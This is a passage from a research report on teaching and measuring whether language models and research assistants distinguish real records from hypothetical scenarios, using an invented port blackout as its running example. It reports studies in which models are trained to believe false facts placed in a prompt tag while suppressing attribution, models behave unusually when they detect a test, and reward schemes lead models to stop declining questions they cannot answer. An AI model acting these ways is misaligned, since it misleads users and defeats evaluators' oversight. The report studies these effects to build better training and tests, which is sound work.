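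Slocum and colleagues wrote their notices in plain English but included no questions that rewarded the model for heeding them. That may be why these clear warnings mostly failed while random strings had an effect, although the two experiments differ in many other ways. A developer who labels scenarios in training data should probably add questions whose answers depend on the labels.

Some labels also reduce the amount of text a model needs in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each document's web address did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only detailed labels speed up training. This is consistent with *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*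 (2025), where specific topics such as "Technology leader biography" helped about as much as web addresses.

A status label would have only a few values, such as record, forecast and supposition, so it probably wouldn't speed up training. But it could still teach a model to tell scenarios from records. A web address can't replace the label, because it shows only where a document comes from.

### Fine-tuning on reliable and unreliable passages

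Fine-tuning, a shorter training stage after pretraining, can teach a model how to treat the passages that a search returns. Lee, Lin and Tan (2025), in *Finetune-RAG*, built 1,653 examples, each with a question, a true passage, a fictitious passage and an answer written from the true passage alone. One pass through the training examples raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 77.0% to 98.2% on a test set of about 165 questions, as graded by GPT-4o.

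The model always had a true passage to use, so the test doesn't cover the case where most models failed the SMeL Test, when fan fiction was the only source. The fictitious passages weren't labeled, so the model must have relied on clues in the text, and it may have learned to recognize their style instead of learning to judge claims. The target answers also teach it to ignore fictitious text completely, which would be wrong for a report that mixes real and hypothetical events.

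In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled passages as having high, medium or low credibility and trained models on about 15,000 examples. The target answers explained how to take the labels into account. The table gives scores, out of 1, on news questions where at least half of the articles were fake.

| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.231 | 0.408 |
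| Llama 2 70B | 0.430 | 0.279 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.204 | 0.315 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to use the labels | not reported | 0.613 |

Adding labels helped two of the untrained models but made the largest one worse. The trained Mistral model did much better than any of them, despite being small. All of these models are old, and current ones may make better use of labels without training.

Credibility is different from status, though. To rate credibility, Pan and colleagues start with a passage's relevance to the question, lower that level if the passage is old, and then take the lower of the result and the source's reliability. The passage about the port blackout would get the label "high", but neither that label nor a good source descriptor would show that the blackout was hypothetical.

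Automatic credibility scores can't supply a status label either. *CrEst* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by how well they agree with the others in a search result, and warns that it can fail when most of those documents are unreliable. Unlabelled news articles about the port blackout would score well because they agree with one another.

### Rewards for citations

Many developers train research assistants with reinforcement learning. A program scores each attempt at a task, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the score depends only on the final answer, the model may stop declining questions it can't answer. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, trained a model this way and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted from the collection. Within 100 training steps, the share it declined to answer fell from 47% to between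 3% and 14%. The scoring did not discourage guessing, because a wrong guess scored no worse than declining.

Some newer rewards also check the citations. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), half of a report's score comes from a rubric, a list of things that a good report on the question should contain. Another 20% comes from format, 20% from citation quality and 10% from sufficient use of search:

*R* = 0.5 *R*(rubric) + 0.2 *R*(format) + 0.2 *R*(citations) + 0.1 *R*(search)

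This formula does little to prevent status errors. If one of ten equally weighted rubric items required the correct status, getting it wrong would lower the score by 0.05 out of 1.

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) break each question into smaller factual statements. An assistant that gets the final answer right earns extra reward for naming the people or things involved, citing pages that support each statement, and connecting the statements to the answer. The larger of their two models scored 24.8% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, compared with 18.9% when it was rewarded only for the answer.

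This training helps an assistant find well-supported answers, but a sentence that presents the port blackout as real could still meet all three requirements. The model that judges the citations gets only the text the assistant retrieved, so if the assistant cited the port report from a search snippet, the judge wouldn't have the foreword either.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* describes a reward model that uses a six-layer decision tree to judge whether sources support an answer, whether they are independent, and how the answer handles conflicts between them. Training a model's answers with this reward alone, while keeping the search results fixed, raised their average grade from 2.83 to 4.19. The assistant in *SOAR* (2026) keeps what it already knew separate from what it retrieved, and its reward checks that each claim matches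 the evidence behind it. A developer could add a statement's status as another layer in the decision tree, or keep suppositions as a third kind of evidence alongside *SOAR*'s two, though nobody seems to have tried either.

### A tag that changes how a model treats statements

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a model to believe whatever appeared inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. They wanted to use it in safety tests because a model that detects it is being tested may behave unusually well. The training documents covered up to 10,000 false facts, and each document was preceded by its fact inside the tag. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model, Qwen3-8B, to 65% after training on 100 facts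 and 86% after 10,000.

The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the trained model's internal activity. These words almost disappeared when a false statement was inside the tag, but not when the same statement was elsewhere in the prompt. This hints that models could also learn status tags, since a short marker changed how a model treated statements it had never seen.

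But Sutradhar and Roger trained for nearly the opposite of what a research assistant needs. When the original model went along with a tagged fact, it almost always said where the fact had come from. After training, it did so less often. The researchers then added a reward that the model earned only by acting on the fact without naming its source, which reduced attribution further. A scenario tag would have to increase attribution, and there seems to be no published test of one. The experiment also suggests that rewarding confident prose without attributions could make status errors more common.

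A scenario tag would also need varied training data. Sutradhar and Roger put some true facts in their tag so that the model wouldn't learn to treat everything inside it as false. A scenario tag would likewise have to cover documents that contain real findings, such as the gap in the port's recovery plan. Their results were weaker on false facts from two public datasets than on facts from their own generator, so a model might also fail to recognise unfamiliar kinds of scenario. The search system would have to add the tag itself and delete any copies already in a web page, so that a hoaxer couldn't tag a false story as a record.

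### Building training pairs

To teach status directly, a developer can put the same passage into two documents, one with a foreword introducing an exercise and the other with a cover page introducing an incident report. Since the passage is identical, the model can't attribute both correctly by relying on the passage's style, its past tense or the port it names.

The table gives target answers for the invented port. The first three rows pair the sentence "On 4 June 2031 the port lost power for nine days" with the question of how long the port was without power. The last row has a question about container traffic, to teach the model that a scenario document can contain facts.

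| Surrounding text | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Foreword to a March 2026 exercise report | "In the scenario of a March 2026 exercise, nine days." |
| Cover page of the port authority's July 2031 incident report | "Nine days, according to the port authority's incident report." |
| None | "One passage says nine days, but I can't tell whether it describes a real event." |
| Foreword to the exercise report, with the 2024 traffic figure in the background chapter | "The port handled 2.1 million containers in 2024, according to the report's background chapter." |

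Yang and colleagues used a similar design for false claims, writing a true and a false version of each claim that differed only in the answer. A simple program that looked at word frequencies could still tell the versions apart slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anyone who builds pairs should run such a program on them, because a model can learn the same accidental clues.

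The wording and position of the notice should vary from pair to pair, and so should the dates. If every scenario were set in the future and every report in the past, the model could learn the same distrust of recent news that Gemini 3 showed. The pairs should include scenarios about past events and real reports dated after the model's earlier training data ends.

Training on the invented incident report could teach the model that the port really had a blackout. Using invented ports reduces this risk. Training the model to produce only the answers, not the documents, should also help. In the chat experiments by Slocum and colleagues, training only on the model's replies implanted less false belief than training on both the replies and the users' messages. Another option is to base the exercise version on a real but little-known incident report, so that the answers about the report are true.

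A few thousand pairs might be enough for a first trial. Lee and colleagues got their improvement from about 1,300 training examples, and the "facts" tag had a large effect after 100 facts, though both experiments taught simpler behaviour.

A research assistant also has to learn to look for the notice. Yang and colleagues added eight copies of a false claim to the collection that search agents used, and asked questions the agents had answered correctly without those copies. The agents switched to the false answer 25% to 34% of the time when they retrieved the page with the real evidence, and 70% to 85% of the time when they didn't.

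The researchers therefore gave agents a bonus for reaching the evidence, whatever they then answered. After the full training, agents followed the false claim in 29% to 31% of cases, 30 to 44 percentage points less often than seven publicly released agents did. But they still reached the evidence only 26% to 27% of the time. A developer training a model with scenario pairs could give the bonus for opening the page that contains the notice.

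### Choosing the reward and the training mix

Suppose a model earns 1 point for the correct status, loses 2 for a status error and loses 1 for a reverse error. If a share *s* of the items are scenarios and the model is right with probability *a* on both kinds, its average score is:

*a* − (1 − *a*)(1 + *s*)

A model that never marks anything as a scenario gets every report right and every scenario wrong, so its average score is 1 − 3*s*. The table compares it with a model that is right 90% of the time.

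| Share of scenarios | Right 90% of the time | Never marks scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.795 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.799 | 0.97 |

When 20% of the items are scenarios, a model that tells scenarios from reports with 90% accuracy clearly scores better than one that treats every item as a report. When only 5% are scenarios, it scores worse, so a model could raise its score by no longer trying to tell them apart. In 100 items with that 5% share, the 90% model would make about half a status error and 9.5 reverse errors on average, while the other model would make five status errors and no reverse errors. The two models score equally when about 7% of the items are scenarios.

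The training mix should therefore contain many more scenarios than the web probably does, at least until the model is good at recognising them. Each training pair contains one scenario and one report, so adding three ordinary reports per pair gives a mix with 20% scenarios. A developer limited to a mix with 5% could instead raise the penalty for a status error from 2 to more than about 3.2, which makes the 90% model the better one again.

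A mix with so many scenarios can also make a model mark too many factual statements as parts of scenarios. Under this reward, the model does better to mark a statement as part of a scenario when the probability that it is one is above 40%. Suppose a passage contains a sign that is four times as common in scenarios as in reports. In a mix with 20% scenarios, there is a 50% chance that the passage comes from one, so the model should mark it. If only 1% of documents in real use are scenarios, the chance is about 4%, and marking the passage would usually be a reverse error. A final stage of training with realistic proportions could correct this, but by then the model must be accurate enough to earn more reward by telling scenarios from reports than by never marking anything as a scenario. With 5% scenarios it has to be right about 93% of the time, and with 1% about 98.5%.

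The model should also be able to answer "undetermined". Yang and colleagues give 0 points for declining to answer a question that has an answer, and show that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. In the status example, the model should call something a fact only if it is more than two-thirds sure (λ = 2), and a scenario only if it is more than half sure (λ = 1). It should answer "undetermined" when the probability of a scenario is between one-third and one-half. When the documents don't settle the status, "undetermined" is the correct answer and should earn the full point.

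Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can cancel the differences between these penalties. The model makes several attempts at the same item, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight attempts at a scenario item are correct and two are status errors, each correct attempt gets +0.58 and each error gets −1.73, whether the penalty was 1, 2 or 10. A status error therefore counts no more than a reverse error, even though the developer meant it to count more.

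Yang and colleagues prove this for groups in which the model either declines or answers wrongly, and the same arithmetic applies to any group with only two different rewards. They avoid the problem by subtracting the average without dividing. Errors in the example then get −2.25 with a penalty of 2 and −1.5 with a penalty of 1. Dividing can also exaggerate a small penalty. Within 50 training steps with λ at 0.1, dividing led models to decline 61% to 79% of questions they could have answered.

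### What developers' written policies ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain that OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, covers honesty and factuality among many other things, and they present tests of how well models follow it. At the core of the Model Spec is a "Chain of Command", which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a way to decide which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.

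The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from the first version of the Model Spec about text from other sources. By default, a model should assume that quotations, attachments and tool outputs contain "untrusted data", and should treat any instructions in them as "information rather than instructions to follow". This protects users when a web page contains instructions aimed at the model. But the port report contains no instructions, so a model could follow the rule and still report the blackout as real, because records and suppositions both count as information.

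Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution* "plays a crucial role in our training process", but that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". A written rule about status would therefore also need training examples and tests. The rule could be short: "When you report what a source says, make clear whether the source presents it as a record, an estimate, a forecast, a supposition or a joke."

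## Measuring whether models get status right

A developer who adds scenario labels, warnings or training pairs needs a way to test whether they work. Existing citation tests are little help because most would count a status error as a good citation.

### Why a status error passes a citation test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple test of citation support. A source *P* supports a sentence *s* if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't give his age.

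The false sentence about the invented port passes this test because graders add the attribution that the answer left out. Anyone who has read the passage would agree that "According to the port report, the port lost power for nine days", but the answer being tested doesn't contain the words "according to the port report".

Rashkin and colleagues treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to other measures, so their test isn't designed to measure truth. Their guidelines require graders to reject an answer that is "missing important context". A strict grader with the whole port report might therefore notice the foreword and reject the sentence, but a grader with only the passage has no reason to reject it.

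That second grader may even reject the correct answer. "In the scenario of a March 2026 exercise, the port loses power for nine days" makes two claims, and a passage from the middle of the report supports only the one about nine days. Under the guidelines, an answer fails if the source doesn't support every part of it, so the grader would reject this true sentence even though it would pass the false one.

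Current scores for research assistants come from a similar test, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which gave research assistants and models with search 100 research tasks written by experts. For each cited statement in their reports, software fetched the linked page and a model decided whether the page supported the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of cited statements judged to be supported, averaged over the tasks. The right-hand column comes from a summary of a later version, *DeepResearch Bench* (2026).

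| System | Citation accuracy, 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 94% | 94% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 83% |
| Grok Deeper Search | 84% | not listed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81% | 78% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 75% |
| Doubao Deep Research | not listed | 53% |
| LangChain's open assistant with GPT-5 | not listed | 33% |

The 2025 results are usually summarized as 78% to 94%, which leaves out weaker systems such as a Perplexity search model that scored only 39%. More importantly, these scores don't measure how many of the supported statements came from a scenario. Suppose a report has 40 cited statements and the linked pages support 32 of them, for a score of 80%. If three of the 32 present scenario events as fact, an editor who deleted those three false sentences would lower the score to 78%.

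The model that judges these citations reads the fetched page, so it could see the port report's foreword if the link led to the full document. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would then reject the sentence about the blackout.

Citation tests are good at finding mistakes other than status errors. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that cited pages failed to confirm 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports. One report dated the end of a British investigation into Amazon to February 2024, while the government page it cited gave 3 November. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links from ten of the systems in DeepResearch Bench and found that 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Both kinds of mistake are visible when the source is checked, but with a status error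 the link works and the page contains the figure.

Some newer tests come closer to measuring status. In *CompareDR* (2026), a model judge gives one verdict on whether the cited source supports a claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. The judge's instructions include "Preserve all conditions, scale, dates, denominator and qualifications". For the port blackout, the judge might answer "supported" for the cited source and "insufficient material" for the full evidence. That combination is a useful warning, but a true finding that appears in only one document would also produce it.

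*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) sorts sources into four tiers by where they come from. The port report comes from a reputable publisher, but that doesn't show whether a statement in it is fact or part of a scenario. No published benchmark seems to score whether an answer gives each statement the correct status.

### Building matched pairs

The simplest test of status uses pairs built like the training pairs. The same account of the port blackout appears once after an exercise report's foreword and once after an incident report's cover page. A model that ignores the label will give the same kind of answer to both versions and get exactly one right.

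A developer must not reuse the training texts in the test. The event's date must also have passed, so the port blackout would have to move from 2031 to, say, early 2026.

The model should be able to search only the documents that the testers supply. On the open web, it could discover that the port doesn't exist and correctly doubt both versions.

Decoy documents can catch models that rely on a single word. One decoy could be a real incident report containing the sentence "Staff had rehearsed this failure in an exercise in March." A model that treats every document containing "exercise" as a scenario will misclassify this report. Another decoy could pair the port exercise report with a question about the recovery plan, where the correct answer is a real finding.

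The testers should then vary the features that are likely to affect the result.

| Feature | Versions | What a change in the error rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the label | On every passage, in the foreword, on the last page, on a separate page | The model isn't looking for labels |
| Publisher | Ministry, research institute, personal blog | The model is judging by reputation |
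| Style | Official report, financial memo, plain story | Realistic writing outweighs the label |
| Date of the event | Before or after the model's training data ends | The model distrusts recent events |
| Other sources | None, a copy that agrees, a record that disagrees | The model notices status only when sources conflict |

Earlier tests with fan fiction, trade reviews and invented papers varied some of these features, but they rewarded models for leaving out the unreliable text.

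The versions in the table make 216 combinations, more than the number of pairs in a 200-pair test. Changing one feature at a time in the same text and counting the texts where the result changes is more efficient. If moving the label from every passage to the foreword turns six correct answers into errors and no errors into correct answers, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. With five such changes, the probability would be about 6%, so six is the smallest number that meets the usual 5% threshold.

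Versions of the same text don't count as independent texts. Suppose a test has 200 pairs made from 50 texts in four versions each, and results for versions of the same text have a correlation of 0.5. The test is then only as precise as one with 80 independent pairs.

### Short answers and long reports

Short questions are easy to grade, but the instructions must let the model state the status. If a prompt allows only a number, the model can only answer "nine days", which is wrong in one version of every pair. A one-sentence limit allows an answer such as "nine days, in the scenario of a March 2026 exercise".

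Asking the model for a long report is closer to real use and gives it more chances to leave out that an event was part of a scenario. The question should be broader, such as how long cyberattacks disrupt ports, with the port document among many others. The testers then look for every place the report uses the planted blackout, including titles, tables and the executive summary.

Evaluators shouldn't rely on links to find those sentences. In one run that Hirsch and colleagues traced, the final report credited a statement to a different World Bank document from the one in the research notes. A distinctive figure, such as nine days and four hours, is easier to follow than a link.

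A model can also avoid errors by leaving the document out. Suppose it mentions the blackout in 40 of 200 reports and presents it as real in 20 of those 40. The error rate is 10% of all reports but 50% of those that mention the blackout. Testers should publish both rates, or a model that leaves the document out more often will look more careful.

### Finding, recognising and writing

A single error rate doesn't show a developer what to fix. The model may never have received the label, may have received it without understanding it, or may have understood it and then left it out. The test should score these stages separately:

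1. **Finding.** Did the label appear anywhere in the text that the model received?
2. **Recognising.** Does the model's reading note, or its answer to a separate question, give the correct status?
3. **Writing.** Does the finished sentence make the status clear?

Suppose the label reaches a model in 120 of 200 scenario documents, and the model recognises the status of 108 of those and writes it correctly for 81. The rates are 60% for finding, 90% for recognising and 75% for writing, or 40.5% overall. Perfect writing would raise the overall rate only to 54%. Finding every label would raise it to 67.5% if the other two rates stayed the same, so a developer should start with retrieval.

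The testers should ask the separate question in a copy of the conversation, because asking about status during the run would remind the model to mention it. Some models will also guess the correct status from the text without having seen the label. Since the main text is identical in both versions, these guesses will produce about as many reverse errors as correct answers.

Scoring the stages requires a log of what the model searched for, opened and wrote down, which outsiders often can't get. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

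### Two models on 200 pairs

Suppose two models each answer questions about 200 pairs of documents, with one scenario and one factual report in each pair. Model A makes 60 status errors and 10 reverse errors. Model B marks about four in five documents as scenarios, so it makes 4 status errors but 120 reverse errors.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of scenarios a model gets right and the share of factual reports it gets right:

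Model A: (140/200 + 190/200) / 2 = 82.5%

Model B: (196/200 + 80/200) / 2 = 69%

Balanced accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy when a test has equal numbers of scenarios and factual reports, but the two differ when one kind is rare. In a test with 20 scenarios and 380 factual reports, a model that marked everything as factual would have an ordinary accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

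A sample of 200 leaves some uncertainty. Model A's status error rate is 30%, and the 95% interval is about 6 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.064

The true rate is therefore probably between 24% and 36%. If the 200 pairs were only as informative as 80 independent ones, as in the earlier example with 50 texts, the interval would be 10 points either way. If the pairs are independent, the 13.5-point gap in balanced accuracy between the two models is too large to be chance, since its interval is only about 5 points either way.

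Scoring each pair jointly gives more information. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both versions right. The error totals don't determine how the errors are distributed across pairs, so the table shows one possible breakdown.

| Result for the pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions correct | 133 | 78 |
| Both presented as fact | 57 | 2 |
| Both presented as a scenario | 7 | 118 |
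| Each presented as the other | 3 | 2 |

Model A gets 66.5% of the pairs right, and Model B gets 39%. A model that always gave the same status would score zero on this measure, though its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The second and third rows show that when Model A gets a pair wrong, it usually treats both items as fact, while Model B usually treats both as scenarios.

Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of error equal weight. If a status error counts twice as much as a reverse error, as in the earlier reward example, Model A's weighted errors total 130 and Model B's total 128, so Model B is slightly better. But scenarios are probably rare on the web. Among 1,000 documents, 10 of them scenarios, Model A would make about 3 status errors and 50 reverse errors, while Model B would make almost no status errors and about 594 reverse errors. Model A is far better in this case, even with status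 errors counted twice. Testers should therefore publish both error rates, so that readers can apply their own weights and their own estimate of how common scenarios are.

"Undetermined" answers need a separate count. A model that always answered "undetermined" would make no status or reverse errors, so the accuracy formulas must count correct answers instead of subtracting errors from the total. A third version of each text, with no foreword or cover page, can show whether the model answers "undetermined" when it should.

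### Can a model grade the answers?

Grading thousands of sentences by hand is slow, so testers usually have a language model do it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether such judges can tell if a document cited in an answer is still in force, which is much like judging its status. The documents were internet technical standards, where a newer standard may replace an older one or only update part of it.

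Each judge received a question with a date, an answer citing a standard, and the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents. In some runs, it also received a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers used 48 replacements and deleted half from the record, so it wrongly listed those 24 old standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

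| Judge | No record | Record lists the standard as "in force" | Same line, marked as an unverified note | Same line, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The judges caught nearly everything when the record was correct, but a simple lookup would have too. When the record had gaps, all four did worse than with no record at all, usually without mentioning a problem. They also did worse when the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. Newer models have since replaced these judges, and the test covers one kind of document, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models or other kinds of documents.

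A developer could easily create the same problem for status by giving a judge a register of known exercises. If the port exercise were missing from the register, the judge might classify the blackout as real even when given the foreword. The warnings helped three of the four judges, but they also brought back false alarms. When GPT-5.5 relied on the record, it wrongly flagged none of the 48 standards that were still in force, but with the warning it wrongly flagged 8.

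Keeping the lookup and the judge apart may work better. In the data from Shah and colleagues, the damaged record alone identifies 24 of the 48 outdated citations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro without the record caught 23 of the other 24. Together they would have caught 47, compared with 25 when Gemini had the damaged record in its input. They would also have raised six false alarms on the 48 decoys instead of none.

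In an early trial by the same researchers, a real model, Qwen 2.5 32B, behaved like Model B. It caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, almost as high a share as the best judges caught. But it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that cited the same standards at a date when they were still in force. Its balanced accuracy was 49%, about the same as guessing. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut the false alarms from 43 to 5.

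Judges should also have to give a reason. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 answers that correctly cited the newer standard, but never on the grounds that the standard was out of date. A test that counted every objection would have recorded 19 false alarms. For status, the reasons could include "presents a supposition as a record" and "presents a record as hypothetical", so that a complaint about a wrong date doesn't count as catching a status error.

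### Checklist questions about certainty

Some LLM judges already use questions that come close to testing status. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model write 30 questions for checking a summary against its source. One checks whether the summary describes an outcome as having already happened when the source calls it "planned, proposed, or speculative". Others check for missing conditions and omitted words such as "may".

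These questions would catch many forecasts that a summary presents as facts. They are less suited to the port report, because the sentence about the blackout contains no "may" and doesn't look speculative. Nearly all of the questions on certainty also look for overstatement, so they would miss most reverse errors. Two additional questions would cover both:

- Does the answer present as real something that the source describes only within a scenario?
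- Does the answer present as hypothetical something that the source reports as real?

Each status question should have its own score, because an average can hide an error. Sheth and colleagues have the judge rate every question from 1 to 10 and then average the ratings within each group of six questions. If a status question gets 1 and the other five get 10, the average is still 8.5.

Breaking the judgement into questions improved accuracy over asking for a verdict directly. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, average balanced accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.9% on summaries in eight languages, and from 76.7% to 81.6% on answers based on retrieved evidence in four languages. But a judge with a balanced accuracy of 75% is a poor tool for measuring a model with 82.5%.

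Judging status may be easier, because the judge doesn't need to compare the answer with the source. Rashkin and colleagues first showed their human graders each answer without its source, since graders who could see the source might use it to fill in what the answer left out. In a matched-pair test, the judge never needs to see the source. It reads the answer and decides what status a reader would assign to the blackout, and a program compares that with the status the testers assigned. This would also keep an incomplete record or the publisher's reputation from misleading the judge. Nobody seems to have tried this method for status.

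### When the test needs people or outside records

Even a good judge distorts low error rates. Du and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 citations. It agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. An equally good status judge would catch 92% of errors and wrongly flag 4% of correct answers. It would report about 61 status errors for Model A, close to the true 60. For Model B, it would report about 12 instead of 4, because most of those flags would be false.

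Testers can correct for this if they know how often the judge catches real errors (*h*) and how often it flags correct answers (*f*):

true error rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

For Model B this gives (0.0576 − 0.04) / (0.92 − 0.04), or 2%, which is right. But *h* and *f* have to come from human labels on the same kind of answer, because a judge's agreement with human labels on ordinary citations is no evidence that it can recognise status.

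People also make mistakes when they label claims. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found that specialists with PhD-level knowledge, working without help, were right about only 60.8% of claims from research reports. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after three more rounds, in which they audited proposed changes to the labels. The researchers publish a reason with every label so that others can challenge it. A status test should also give a reason for each label, because some sentences will be ambiguous. For example, "The exercise showed that the port can lose power for nine days" might describe a supposition or a real conclusion about the port's equipment.

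AI-assisted labels need the same care. Shah and colleagues first developed their test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, using labels that an AI assistant had drafted and people had checked. Those labels failed their quality checks, so they based their results on the internet standards, where the labels came from the publisher's record.

Grading needs more outside help for some documents than for others. In a matched-pair test, the testers know the correct status because they wrote the forewords and cover pages. For a real exercise report, a person should establish the status from the whole original document before any model grades answers about it. If the copy has no foreword, that person needs an outside record, as in the earlier procedure for assigning status, or a reply from the organisers.

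A web search can't replace such a record. Zhu and colleagues had models check their false documents by searching for support for the main claim and finding out whether the named institution published that kind of work. The models could answer only "real" or "mis", for misleading. The port's exercise report would pass the institution check because the institution does publish exercises. But the rules treat a claim as misleading if no other source supports it, so the real finding about the recovery plan could be marked misleading along with the blackout.

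Long reports take people the most time to grade. In Du and colleagues' study, experts spent 225 hours grading 600 reports on general quality. At that rate, one grader would need 150 hours for the 400 reports from 200 pairs. Grading would take much less time if graders saw only the sentences about the planted event and enough surrounding text to understand them.

### Leaked items and artificial documents

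A published test item can end up in a model's training data or search results, which could distort its score on status in both directions. A web page explaining that the port is invented would help the model with the scenario version but encourage it to dismiss the factual one. Bixonimania became a poor test in much the same way, once news articles had explained that it was made up.

Testers can check for leaks by asking the model how long the port was without power but supplying no documents. If it answers "nine days", and that figure is too unusual to guess, it has probably seen the item before. Testers can also keep half of the pairs private. If a model gets 90% of 200 public pairs right but only 80% of 200 similar private ones, the 10-point gap, with a 95% interval of about 7 points either way, suggests a leak. Replacing names and figures from time to time makes memorised answers useless,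 but it also makes results from different versions harder to compare. *DeepFact* continues to revise its labels after release despite this drawback.

Test documents written by a language model can make the scenario too easy to identify. Both versions in a pair share the same main text, so a model can't use it to tell which is the scenario, but a generated foreword may be unusually clear, with a sentence like "All events in this report are hypothetical" at the top. Real notices are often vaguer and share a page with acknowledgements, so testers should adapt the wording of notices from real exercise reports. Artificial documents may also make a model suspect a test, as Gemini 3 did with genuine news, and a model that suspects a test may call everything a simulation.

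Results from one type of document may not hold for another. In tests by Shah and colleagues, Gemma caught 29 of 33 outdated citations when the old and new standards had nearly the same title, but only 2 of 15 when the titles differed. Similarly, a model might learn to recognise scenarios in port reports but miss them in investment memos.

The test should therefore include some real exercise reports and real incident reports, even though they can't form exact pairs. Fifty real scenarios would be a bare minimum. If a model made status errors on 30% of 200 artificial scenarios and 45% of 50 real ones, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the testers could barely tell whether real documents were harder.
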